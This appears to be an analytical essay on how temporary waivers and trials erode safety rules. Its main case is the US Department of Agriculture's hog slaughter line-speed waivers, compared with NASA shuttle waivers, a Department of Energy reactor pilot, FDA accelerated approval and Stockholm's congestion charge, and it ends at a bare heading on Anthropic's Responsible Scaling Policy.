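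Gino and Bazerman never told the approvers in their study that an inflated estimate was temporary, so even a successful replication would not show whether the word "trial" makes people more willing to accept a weaker safeguard. A simple experiment could test this by describing the same exemption to one group as permanent and to another as a three-month trial.

People could, however, reasonably approve the trial more readily, because an exemption that really ends after three months exposes people to less risk than a permanent one and may provide useful evidence. A higher approval rate for the trial would therefore not be a sign of bias. To test for bias, the experiment would need a second stage, in which researchers tell both groups that the three months have passed without anyone collecting useful evidence, and ask whether the exemption should now be permanent. If the people who had approved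 a trial were then more likely to say yes than the people who had considered a permanent exemption from the start, the difference in risk would not fully explain the effect of calling the exemption a trial.

### From penny jars to safety committees

Each penny jar held $10, so an estimate of $14 was wrong, and every approval in the last six rounds was a mistake or a lie. A proposed revision to a safety policy has no such correct answer to compare it with. It may remove a useful check or a useless one, and a committee that approves ten revisions in a row may have been right every time. These experiments could at best show that people become lenient towards gradual change, not that the change they accept is harmful.

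Gino and Bazerman's participants made each decision in a few seconds and finished within one session, while a company might revise its policy once a year. Longer gaps give reviewers time to investigate, but they may also forget what the rule used to require, and some of the people who wrote the first version will have left.

Groups may do better or worse than individuals. One sceptical member can raise an objection that everyone else missed. But Gino and Bazerman point out that people take less responsibility when they share a decision, and that the approvers in their experiment may have been more lenient because they knew a computer would check some of the estimates. A committee whose decisions go to a board for final approval could be lenient for the same reason.

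Organisations also keep written records, whereas an approver in round 11 had only a memory of the first jar. A committee can compare the first version of its policy with the latest draft, even if it didn't notice the steps in between. A more realistic experiment would give panels of reviewers ten successive revisions of a fictional safety policy, each removing a little protection. Half the panels would compare each revision with the previous version and half with the original, and the researchers would count how many panels in each group approved the tenth revision.

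## Slaughter line speeds in the United States, 1997 to 2026

A large American pork plant under traditional inspection may slaughter at most 1,106 hogs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. Inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), stand along the line and examine each carcass as it passes. Consumers depend on inspectors having time to spot faeces or signs of disease, and the plant's workers, who repeat the same few cuts all day, need a pace their arms can tolerate. Since 1997 the department has let some plants run faster, first in a pilot, then under a general rule that a court partly struck down, and then in a second trial. In February 2026 it proposed abolishing the limit for every plant in its newer inspection system.

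### Five hog plants in a pilot

FSIS designed the pilot in 1997 and called it the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project, or HIMP. Under HACCP, a plant works out in advance where its process could make food unsafe and then monitors those points. In its proposal to abolish the limit, FSIS (2026) says the pilot was meant to test whether new procedures could encourage innovation and still protect consumers at least as well as the old ones. Twenty chicken plants, five turkey plants and five hog plants took part under waivers. At the hog plants, company employees took over removing unfit animals, trimming contamination and marking defects before a government inspector looked at the carcass. The plants also chose their own line speeds.

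HIMP was a case of layering because it added a second inspection system beside the first and left the limit of 1,106 hogs an hour in place for everyone else. It began with a sensible question, but in 2013 the department's Inspector General reported that in 15 years FSIS had not critically assessed whether the new system had measurably improved food safety at each plant, according to a passage of the audit in the Washington Examiner's *BBQ warning*. In effect, five large hog plants had held a waiver all that time.

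The audit also counted noncompliance records, which inspectors write when a plant breaks a rule. Three of the ten hog plants with the most records were HIMP plants, including the one at the top of the list, the trade magazine Meat+Poultry reported. The programme included only five of the country's more than 600 hog plants. A high count doesn't prove that the meat was dirtier, because big plants collect more records than small ones and the pilot was supposed to free inspectors for more checks away from the line. Traditional inspection was not a reliable basis for comparison either. At 8 of the 30 plants the auditors visited, inspectors did not always examine internal organs properly or did not act against violations, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Food Safety and Inspection Service*.

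FSIS eventually compared the two systems in *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014), which used inspection findings from 2006 to 2010 and from 2012 to 2013. The agency later relied on the pilot to conclude that HIMP protected the public at least as well as traditional inspection. The pilot did produce evidence, but it came from only five hog plants, and the agency was judging its own programme.

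### The 2019 rule and the 2021 judgment

In October 2019 FSIS opened a version of HIMP to all plants that slaughter market hogs, under the name New Swine Slaughter Inspection System. Plants could choose whether to join, and those that did had no maximum line speed as long as they kept "process control", meaning their procedures reliably prevented contamination. FSIS also planned to station at most three inspectors on each line, rather than the seven at comparable traditional plants, and to use the others for checks elsewhere in the plant.

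The agency had tried the arrangement at one plant in 2017, under another waiver. In a comment opposing the rule, the ASPCA (an animal-welfare charity) and another group said that the plant had to slow down two weeks after it started. They offered this as proof that the speeds were too high, but it could equally be a sign that someone was monitoring the plant and the safeguard worked.

The 2018 draft of the rule also compared injury rates from 2002 to 2011 at the five HIMP plants with those at 24 traditional plants, and the HIMP plants had fewer injuries on average. The USDA Inspector General's *FSIS Rulemaking Process for the Proposed Rule* (2020) later concluded that FSIS had not adequately checked whether these data were reliable. By then FSIS no longer relied on the comparison. In the draft it had accepted that judgements about line speed should consider the effects on employees, but in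 the final rule it said that it had drawn no conclusions about worker safety and had no authority to regulate it.

The United Food and Commercial Workers Union (UFCW) sued, and on 31 March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the part of the rule that removed the speed limit. The court found that FSIS had acted arbitrarily and capriciously by inviting comments on worker safety and then failing to consider them. It also pointed out that FSIS claimed working conditions were outside its powers, while the same rule required plants to attest each year that they had a programme to monitor and document those conditions.

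The limit of 1,106 hogs an hour returned on 30 June 2021, but the rest of the new system stayed in place. The original rule had combined that limit with seven inspectors on the line. Plants in the new system now had the same limit but at most three inspectors, and company employees sorted the carcasses before inspection. Someone who checked only the speed would have wrongly thought that the court had restored the original baseline.

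### A time-limited trial

In November 2021, less than five months after the limit returned, FSIS announced a "time-limited trial" developed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Plants in the new system could apply for a waiver to run faster while researchers studied the effect on workers. This was a reasonable response to a court that had faulted FSIS for ignoring workers. Between March and August 2022, six plants received waivers for maximum speeds of 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. At the top speed, a carcass passes every 2.5 seconds. By 2024 they slaughtered about 19% of the country's market hogs.

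FSIS then judged that the first data were not robust enough to show how line speed affected workers. In February 2024 it modified the waivers so researchers could collect better data, and set them to expire on 15 January 2025. It published the study on 9 January 2025 and the next day extended the waivers to 15 May so the incoming leadership could read it. In March the USDA announced another extension and said it would start work on a rule to raise speeds. In April FSIS extended the waivers until that work was finished.

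Each step had a plausible reason, but none required anyone to find that the higher speeds were safe. The waivers no longer have an end date, although FSIS told the plants that they will lapse whether or not the new rule passes.

Meanwhile the industry had come to depend on the extra capacity. When FSIS extended the waivers in January 2025, the National Pork Producers Council thanked it for "maintaining increased packing capacity", according to American Ag Network's *NPPC Welcomes Line Speeds Study Results, Encourages FSIS to Make Program Permanent*. A year later the department cited how long the arrangement had lasted as a reason to make it permanent. In its announcement, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026), it said the change would help plants that had "operated for years under a patchwork of waivers, pilots, and temporary measures". The department had created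 that patchwork itself, and a firm decision to keep the limit at 1,106 would also give plants the certainty they need when buying equipment.

### The food safety evidence

FSIS bases its case partly on noncompliance rates for six regulations on sanitation and HACCP. It compared the six trial plants with large traditional plants in two periods. In the first, from May 2020 to June 2021, the 2019 rule was in force and the plants that later joined the trial had no speed limit. The second ran from the start of each plant's waiver to February 2025.

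| Noncompliance rate (%) | Traditional, 2020–21 | Trial plants, 2020–21 | Traditional, 2022–25 | Trial plants, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sanitation | 5.94 | 0.31 | 5.86 | 0.73 |
| Sanitation procedures | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sanitation monitoring and corrective actions | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| HACCP verification | 1.20 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| HACCP recordkeeping | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
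| HACCP monitoring and corrective actions | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The trial plants did better on five of the six regulations in the first period and on four in the second. FSIS adds that its inspectors checked the treatment of live animals at these plants 25,821 times and found only eleven violations, none egregious. It never had to revoke a waiver.

These are good results, but they don't isolate the effect of speed, because the trial plants had volunteered and also used a different inspection system from the traditional plants. The six regulations also leave out the requirement that plants prevent faecal contamination of carcasses, where hurried work or inspection would matter most, although HACCP checks may partly cover it.

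FSIS compared two periods in which the six plants could run faster and left out the one in between. From 30 June 2021 until their waivers began, a gap of eight to thirteen months, the plants were in the same inspection system but under the 1,106 limit. Violation rates from that gap would show whether the plants had more violations when they sped up. They would not settle whether speed was the cause, since other things also changed in those years, but they would be more informative than a comparison with different plants under different inspection.

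The other main figure is the *Salmonella* rate. The six trial plants tested carcasses every week after chilling, and an average of 1.63% of samples were positive. FSIS compares this with 1.66% in a national survey (95% confidence interval 0.82% to 2.51%). But the survey dates from 2010 and 2011, so it can't show what the same plants would have found at 1,106 hogs an hour in 2023. FSIS has no recent national figure because it responded to the survey's low result by ending routine *Salmonella* testing of market hogs. The six-plant average can also obscure a high rate at one plant.

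FSIS also checked that each plant stayed within its own control limits. Its example of a limit, taken from a 1996 rule, allows up to 6 positives in 55 samples, or 10.9%. A plant whose true rate had risen to 8%, about five times the trial average, would still pass about 85% of the time. This resembles policy drift, because contamination has fallen far below the level the limit allows.

Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), which consumer groups and the UFCW signed, objects that without a common *Salmonella* standard for pork, nobody can tell whether any plant or type of plant has reduced contamination. The coalition also cites FSIS's earlier prediction that faster poultry lines would raise *Salmonella* rates unless plants took measures to compensate. It quotes an inspector who said in 2018 that lines were mostly "running so fast it is impossible to see anything on the carcass".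 That is one anonymous account from before the trial, but it identifies a weakness in the noncompliance figures, because if inspectors see less at higher speeds, they will write fewer records.

In the coalition's latest estimate, pork caused 11.7% of *Salmonella* illnesses, up from 9.3% a decade earlier. The increase doesn't show that faster lines are to blame, because pork's share would also rise if other foods became safer, and most hogs are still slaughtered at plants without a waiver.

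### What the worker study found

The department summarised the worker study as finding that faster lines did not increase the risk of injury at five of the six plants. *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) presents the same results as more mixed. The researchers measured 574 workers while each plant ran for several days at 1,106 hogs an hour and for several days at its higher trial speed. They scored each worker on the force and repetition of hand movements, and a score above 1 meant a high risk of disorders such as carpal tunnel syndrome. At one plant, risk was significantly higher at the trial speed, and at another it was significantly lower. They found no significant association between speed and risk at the other four.

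The study found no significant association at four of the six plants, but with fewer than a hundred workers per plant on average, it could easily have missed a modest increase. FSIS groups these four plants with the one that improved, which gives five out of six. One could just as well group them with the one that got worse and report that five out of six plants failed to become safer. Harris-Adamson and colleagues stressed that raising speed while reducing risk was possible, but that they had seen it at only one of the six plants.

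The study found a closer link between risk and the "piece rate", the number of hogs or parts that one worker handles per minute. If four workers share a job by each taking every fourth hog, each handles 4.6 a minute at a line speed of 1,106 hogs an hour and 6.0 at 1,450. Adding a fifth worker at the higher speed would lower the rate to 4.8. Each additional piece per minute was associated with 7% higher odds of being at high risk. The study supports FSIS's point that a plant can run faster without overworking anyone, but only if it hires enough people. Plants were free to change their staffing during the measurements.

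FSIS estimates that, under the proposed rule, a plant already in the new system would increase its line speed by about 15% and add about four workers per line and shift. Four extra workers would keep the piece rate constant for about 27 existing ones (4 ÷ 0.15). But FSIS counts 36 existing workers per line when it estimates training costs for plants that switch from traditional inspection, so four may well be too few. Some jobs may have slack or use machines that can keep up without more workers, but the proposal doesn't require plants to hire even four.

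Other findings are harder to reconcile with the department's account. At the trial speeds, 46% of the workers the team assessed were at high risk. About 43% reported moderate or severe pain in their arms or hands over the previous year, and the odds of such pain were 31% higher for every additional 100 hogs an hour of trial speed. FSIS does not mention the 31% figure in its summary of the study's findings. The figure deserves some caution, because a year of pain can't be attributed to a few days at one speed or the other. It presumably reflects differences between six plants, which may also have differed in ways other than speed.

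How plants were selected matters more for the findings on worker safety than for those on food safety. FSIS reports that every plant in the new system met the trial's food safety conditions, so those conditions excluded nobody. But to join the trial, a plant also needed three years without an OSHA citation and could not be under OSHA inspection at the time. The worker study therefore describes only plants that met those conditions and wanted to take part, while the proposal would let plants with worse records speed up too.

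Both sides have overstated the results. The Republican chairs of the two congressional agriculture committees called it reassuring that the studies proved higher speeds were "not a leading factor" in risks to workers, Manufacturing Dive reported. Responding to the 2026 proposal, Mark Lauritsen of the UFCW said the department was ignoring its own research, which in his view showed that faster lines increase the risk of harm, according to The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds*. The hog study found such an increase at one plant. Lauritsen's point about workload is stronger, because the department plans to raise speeds without limiting workload, which its own researchers linked most closely to injury.

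### What the 2026 proposal would remove

The proposal would let all 17 plants in the new system set their own line speeds, and would end the trial along with most of its conditions. FSIS estimates the net benefit at about $253 million a year, within a range of $106 million to $408 million, and nearly all of it would go to the industry.

| | In the trial | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may run faster | Plants with 120 days in the new system, no recent food safety or humane-handling enforcement, and no OSHA citation in three years | Any plant in the new system that keeps process control |
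| Maximum speed | A figure in each plant's waiver | None, but the inspector in charge may slow the line |
| Bacteria | *Salmonella* tests, with results shared with FSIS | Tests for microbes, with no duty to join the data-sharing programme |
| Working conditions | Annual attestation, and a study by outside researchers | Neither, though OSHA's rules still apply |

The attestation applies to all 17 plants today, not just the six in the trial. It never required much, since FSIS did not evaluate what plants wrote and only forwarded it to OSHA. Losing the *Salmonella* data would be more serious, because FSIS would stop requiring it just as eleven more plants, which slaughter 45.6% of the country's market hogs, were allowed to run their lines faster.

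FSIS now argues that it need not consider workers. It relies on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about environmental reviews, which it says overrides the 2021 judgment. A court would have to decide whether that reasoning extends to slaughterhouses. In case it doesn't, FSIS adds that the worker study's findings "provide no basis for USDA to decline to remove the limit". The department lost in 2021 because it had not justified removing the limit, and it now treats the lack of proof of harm as a reason to remove it. Long pilot programmes tend to shift the burden of proof in this way.

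The limit of 1,106 hogs an hour would stay in the regulations for traditional plants. But for its cost estimates, FSIS assumes that the ten largest of those plants would switch to the new system within ten years. Plants without a limit would then slaughter about 92% of market hogs. This would be a case of displacement, because the limit would remain in force but slow down hardly any plants.

No final rule appears to have followed by early October 2026. The comment period closed on 20 April, and the government's regulatory agenda for 2026 still lists the measure as a proposal, according to Mondaq's *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions*.

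In May 2026 FSIS published a final rule ending the requirement that company sorters in the new system cut open certain lymph nodes and feel the internal organs, according to Congress.wiki's *Visual Post-Mortem Inspection in Swine Slaughter Establishments* (2026). HIMP had moved sorting from government inspectors to company employees, and this rule removed part of what those employees had to do. It is fair to question whether the two checks still caught anything. But PolicyRisk's *USDA Tells Pig Inspectors* reports that the rule, which took effect on 20 July, may also let plants manage with three to five fewer sorters per line. FSIS expects plants to add about that many people when they speed up.

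Poultry has followed a similar path. In 2014, FSIS set a limit of 140 chickens a minute for its new poultry system but gave 20 former HIMP plants waivers to continue at higher speeds, according to the agency's parallel proposal for poultry. According to Food Engineering's *USDA Considers Proposals to Update Line Speed Rules* (2026), that proposal would keep a numerical limit but raise it to 175 for every chicken plant in the system, and from 55 to 60 for turkeys. The companion study of chicken plants found 81% of workers at high risk and again linked the risk to piece rate.

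### The case that the department was learning

FSIS seemed to want an answer when it rejected its own first data and paid for better measurements. It hired outside researchers, let them observe the same plants at both speeds, and published results that embarrassed the industry. HIMP's hog plants never had such a study. The 1,106 limit belonged to a system with seven inspectors on the line, and there is no reason to assume that it is right for a system with three inspectors and company sorters. The correct figure could be higher or lower, and it probably differs from plant to plant.

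The most useful finding is that limiting line speed is a crude way to protect workers. A limit on the piece rate, or a requirement to add staff in proportion to speed, would follow directly from the study and would let a well-staffed plant run faster than 1,106 hogs an hour. FSIS says it has no power to write such a rule and only encourages plants to follow the study's recommendations. OSHA can set workplace standards, but the proposal would let plants speed up their lines before OSHA has set one.

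## Waivers and trials in spaceflight, nuclear power, medicines and road pricing

FSIS, the US meat inspection agency, extended its line-speed waivers until the Department of Agriculture proposed abolishing the limit. Other public programmes have ended differently. NASA lost two space shuttles after years of flying with known flaws. The US Department of Energy rewrote its safety rules for a reactor pilot and beat the pilot's deadline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies postpone proof that their drugs work, and Congress later tightened the terms. Stockholm ended its trial of road charges on the announced date and held a vote before the charge returned.

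### Shuttle flaws that became routine

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets. The design specifications allowed no hot-gas damage to the O-rings, but it occurred on some flights. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's inquiry into the second shuttle loss, describes that decision as a turning point. From then on, engineers judged new damage against what earlier flights had survived, not the original design, and each slightly worse case that ended safely widened the range they considered normal.

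The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the term describes how departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers wanted data on how cold affected the seals, but this work stayed a low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

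In December 1985, NASA closed the rocket booster's joint problem in its reporting system. The next month, on the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer recommended a delay, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes the launch as a mistake that engineers and managers made step by step. She had expected to find misconduct, but she told Times Higher Education that what she first took for violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". If she is right, an auditor who looked only for broken rules would have missed the problem.

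NASA repeated the pattern with the foam that insulated the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam from one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, had come off on about 10% of the flights for which visible evidence exists. In October 2002 a large piece damaged one of the rockets. Managers classified this incident as less serious than earlier ones. They set the deadline for a fix after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. In January 2003 foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Managers refused to obtain pictures of the wing that could have shown the danger, so engineers had to prove it without them. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

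NASA recorded many of the shuttle's near misses, but it treated the shuttle's survival as evidence that the damage was harmless. The run of 87 safe flights between the two losses was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Two losses in the first 113 flights suggest a risk of about 1 in 57 per flight, and at that risk the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is (1 − 2/113)^87, or about 21%.

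NASA also had a formal system of waivers. By 2003 it was tracking 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 involved parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The number of waivers doesn't prove carelessness, since NASA issued one whenever it could not redesign or replace a part on the list. The missing reviews are stronger evidence of erosion, because what engineers knew about a part could change a lot in ten years.

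NASA cut its waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500 after the accident, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005). Thousands had covered parts that no longer flew, redesigned systems or outdated procedures, and some were duplicates. The drop in waivers therefore overstates the reduction in risk, but it helped managers see which risks they were still accepting. Kelly also reports 1,672 waivers for critical systems in 2003, about half the board's number, so the two counts probably used different definitions.

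The board proposed that an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, should be the only body able to grant waivers.

The board recognised that accident inquiries work backwards from a disaster, which makes the warnings seem more obvious than they were at the time. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared flying with the O-ring problem to Russian roulette, but the board replied that this was clear only in hindsight and that each decision, taken alone, had seemed correct. NASA had also grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over other faults such as wiring malfunctions. Inquiries also rarely look at flaws that engineers accepted and that never caused an accident, so they can't show how often accepting a flaw is a mistake.

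### A reactor pilot with rewritten rules

Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regulated commercial reactors in the United States, while the Department of Energy has regulated its own reactors, typically a handful on government property. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects from ten companies. The companies would pay for their own reactors and operate them under the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence.

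The pilot is a case of layering. It extended the department's authority to privately owned reactors that would otherwise have needed NRC approval even for testing. The department still expects the companies to obtain NRC licences before they sell reactors commercially, according to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*.

The department also changed the rules for using that authority. It regulates reactors partly through internal directives called orders, which it can change without public comment but has usually published in a database. For the pilot, officials rewrote orders on nuclear safety and security and shared them with the ten companies. The public learned of the new orders on 28 January 2026, when the broadcaster NPR reported that it had obtained copies (Michigan Public, 2026). A month later, Michigan Public reported that the orders were on the website of the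 department's Idaho office, along with revised standards and policy documents. The department had told NPR this in response to a freedom of information request, and said it had published the documents "to ensure broad public access".

Two other changes were public from the start. In January the department proposed revising its worker-safety regulation to speed up the pilot, and invited comments. Within a week of NPR's first report, it also announced that firms building advanced reactors could seek exemptions from environmental reviews, as Worth reported. By contrast, the companies saw the rewritten orders before the public did, which would have made this a silent revision even if every new order had been an improvement.

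Critics think the orders are considerably worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, accuses the department of rewriting hundreds of safeguards that drew on lessons from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and warns that the changes may reach beyond the pilot. A count of rewritten safeguards doesn't show how much protection each one gave, and the group clearly favours the NRC's stricter process. But without an open comparison of the old and new orders before the new ones took effect, outsiders could not challenge particular changes in time.

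The Department of Energy's stated defence is mostly about speed and flexibility. In a standard for the pilot, it describes the new process as a "streamlined regulatory pathway". Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) lists the benefits the department claims for the worker-safety changes, including cost savings and "improved worker engagement". Under the new process, a company must still agree a safety design with the department, submit a preliminary and then a final safety analysis, and pass a readiness review.

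Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* offers a better argument for the pilot. Nuclear developers have often first tested a design by building a full-scale commercial plant, where mistakes are most expensive. Small test reactors let them find problems earlier. This is a good reason to build test reactors, but it doesn't explain why the department had to rewrite the safety orders out of public view.

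Four companies in the programme brought reactors to criticality within a month: Antares on 4 June 2026, Valar on 18 June, Deployable Energy on 30 June and Aalo on 4 July. The department announced that it had exceeded the president's goal. But Trump's order set up the pilot for reactors outside the national laboratories, and all except Valar's, in Utah, started up at Idaho National Laboratory. On a strict reading, only one reactor counted towards the goal by the deadline.

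Seven new reactor designs reached criticality between January and 22 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). Four came from the original pilot's eleven projects, one (Deployable's) came from a successor programme, and two were experiments at a government centre in Nevada. The department had chosen Deployable for the successor programme in April, before any reactor in the original pilot had started up.

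The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning that the reactor sustained a chain reaction but produced almost no heat. Even if all five start-ups under the two programmes went without an accident, they could by themselves rule out only an accident rate above about 45% per start-up, at 95% confidence (from (1 − p)^5 = 0.05). Engineers have good reason to believe that the true rate is far lower, because they understand the physics well and have decades of experience with other reactors. But a test that produces little heat provides little evidence about whether a reactor can cool itself safely at full power.

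The next tests are harder. In late October the department approved a final safety analysis for Radiant's reactor, the first to cover full-power operation, and by 19 November the reactor was in its readiness review. Last Energy was waiting for the same review of a reactor with the full-scale core of its 20-megawatt commercial design. Antares had already dismantled its first reactor and planned to run the next one at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

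### Drugs approved before the proof

A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients before it can sell it in the United States. Since 1992 the FDA has also granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious conditions on weaker evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must still confirm the benefit in a further trial after approval. For people dying of a disease without a good treatment, waiting for that proof could be worse than taking a drug that may not work.

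After approval, however, the company has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, because it can already sell the drug and the trial might show that the drug doesn't work. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

The FDA's controversial approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, against the vote of its advisory committee, drew attention to the problem. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) then examined 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. It published its findings in September 2022 as *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*.

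The audit found that 104 of the 278 approvals, or 37%, still had unfinished trials. That figure overstates the delays. MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial* notes that 70 of the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, and many of their trials would not have been due yet. BioPharma Dive reported that about a third of the unfinished trials were past their original planned completion date. That is roughly 35 drugs, or one approval in eight. Four companies were more than five years late, according to Medical Economics.

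But the audit's measure also misses some delays, because a late trial no longer counts as overdue once it finishes. A later study in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by HCPLive, found that most confirmatory studies had missed their agreed completion dates. The study could not establish why. Some delays have good reasons, for instance when a better treatment appears during the trial and makes the original comparison outdated.

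These delays are expensive even if a drug turns out to work. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion over a few years on 18 drugs with overdue trials, according to BioWorld's *US OIG looks at accelerated approvals by the numbers*. Some of that spending may have helped patients, but nobody yet knew how much.

In December 2022 Congress included stronger oversight in a spending law, having just left it out of a law renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA. According to RAPS, the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The spending law also clarified how the FDA can withdraw an approval.

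The first of these powers matters most because it lets the FDA make companies start the trial while they still need its permission to sell the drug. But the FDA can choose not to use it, and an overdue trial still doesn't automatically end an approval.

In January 2025 the HHS inspector general published a second review, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, which identified concerns with 3 of 24 drugs. The review found no systemic problems, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). The FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies but rejected a recommendation that would have sent more applications to its internal accelerated approval council. The review covered how the FDA approved drugs, not how quickly companies finished their trials, so it can't show whether the 2022 law has reduced delays.

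### Stockholm switches off its charge

Stockholm's road-charging trial broke the Social Democrats' 2002 election promise of "No Tolls". The Greens held the balance of power after the election and demanded road charges in return for their support, according to Hamilton in *Congestion Charges in Stockholm*. The charge was a tax under Swedish law, so the national parliament had to approve it.

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (€1 to €2) each time they crossed a boundary around the inner city, up to a maximum of 60 kronor a day. Evenings and weekends were free. Algers (2007) lists the trial's aims, which included cutting traffic on the most congested roads by 10–15%, raising average speeds and reducing emissions.

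The city also added buses, train capacity and park-and-ride places. The extra public transport ran from 31 August 2005 until the end of 2006 (Eliasson 2008), so researchers could observe traffic with better public transport but no charge for four months before the trial and five months after it. This made it easier to separate the effect of the charge from that of the extra transport. FSIS left the equivalent period out of its line-speed comparison.

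In *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues report that congestion fell by more than expected. They believe that noticeably faster journeys were crucial in changing public opinion. By Hamilton's figures, support rose from 20% before the trial to 52%, and later to 65%. Eliasson chaired the expert group that evaluated the trial, so he was partly assessing work he had taken part in. But Miljöavgiftskansliet (2006), the city office that ran the evaluation, put all the evaluation reports online before the September vote, so others could check them.

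Not everyone agreed that the charge was worthwhile. *The Stockholm Toll*, an economic evaluation, found that the costs exceeded the benefits by more than a billion kronor a year. These costs included 730 million kronor to run the system and 580 million for additional public transport. The charge may not have made all of that public transport necessary, but leaving out the 580 million would still leave roughly half the loss. Critics could accept that traffic had fallen and still dispute whether the reduction justified the cost.

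The charge stopped on 31 July as planned. In September, voters in the city approved making it permanent. About half of the neighbouring municipalities also held votes, and a majority of all votes cast in the county opposed the charge. However, *The Stockholm congestion charging system* notes that this total is distorted because most of the municipalities where polls showed greater support had not held a vote. A new national government considered the results for a few weeks, then decided to bring the charge back in August 2007. From 2006 to 2008, traffic in the charging zone fell by 18%, according to CIVITAS's *Preparing a congestion charging scheme*.

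Stockholm was unusual because it lifted its road charge for a year before making it permanent. The original agreement was for a trial of several years, which would have given people more time to adapt to the charge and made it harder to end.

### What the four cases have in common

| | End date | Source of data | Who decided on continuation | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle waivers | Many remained for over ten years without review | NASA and its contractors | Managers who were also responsible for cost and schedule | Redesigned parts and delayed flights |
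| Reactor pilot | A deadline for results, but not for ending the pilot | Companies, with reviews by the department | The department running the pilot | Low for small tests, but rising as companies invest |
| Accelerated approval | A date for each trial, but the approval continues if the company misses it | Companies, with later audits by HHS OIG | The FDA | Patients lose a drug that may work, and companies lose sales |
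| Stockholm charge | 31 July 2006, when the charge stopped | An expert group, with all reports public | The national government, after local votes | Low, since the city had already removed the charge |

An end date made the biggest difference in Stockholm, where the charge stopped on that date and anyone who wanted it to continue had to persuade voters and the government. Under accelerated approval, a company that misses its deadline can keep selling the drug until the FDA acts, so delay favours the company. The reactor pilot's deadline pressed the department to approve reactors quickly, but did not require it to stop and evaluate the rewritten orders afterwards.

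Independent data was available before the vote in Stockholm, but some of the data in the other cases came too late. The audit of accelerated approvals was published thirty years after the programme began, although it helped show Congress how many trials were late. The Columbia board counted the unreviewed waivers after fourteen astronauts had died in two accidents.

Ending the department's reactor pilot now would mainly disappoint companies with small test reactors. But Aalo is already moving into a million-square-foot factory, and Antares expects to supply electricity to military bases by September 2028. The more such plans depend on the new process, the harder it will be to restore the old orders, even if the full-power tests reveal problems.

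Stockholm's road-pricing trial faced an easier problem than a safety pilot does. Drivers could see within weeks whether traffic had improved, while the shuttle could fly 87 times without revealing the danger. People also noticed the new charge at once, whereas most people endangered by a weaker safety rule never hear about the change. For the shuttle's O-rings in 1985, an independent engineer with the power to stop a launch would probably have been more useful than a public vote.

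Stockholm's trial also helped supporters of the congestion charge win over a hostile public. People who want to weaken a safety rule could use a trial in the same way, and some would be right to if the rule were useless. Rising support is therefore not evidence that a pilot is safe. In Stockholm, people could at least check their new opinions against published measurements.

These four cases can't show how often pilots erode rules, because they are all well documented and were chosen for their different outcomes. No published study seems to estimate how often temporary safety exemptions become permanent. Such a study would need to track pilots and waivers from the day each began, including unreported ones that ended on time. The audit of accelerated approvals comes closest, because it covered three decades of approvals and not only the notorious ones. But its finding that one in eight had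 an overdue trial measures delay in a single programme, and some of those late trials may eventually show that the drugs work.

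## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

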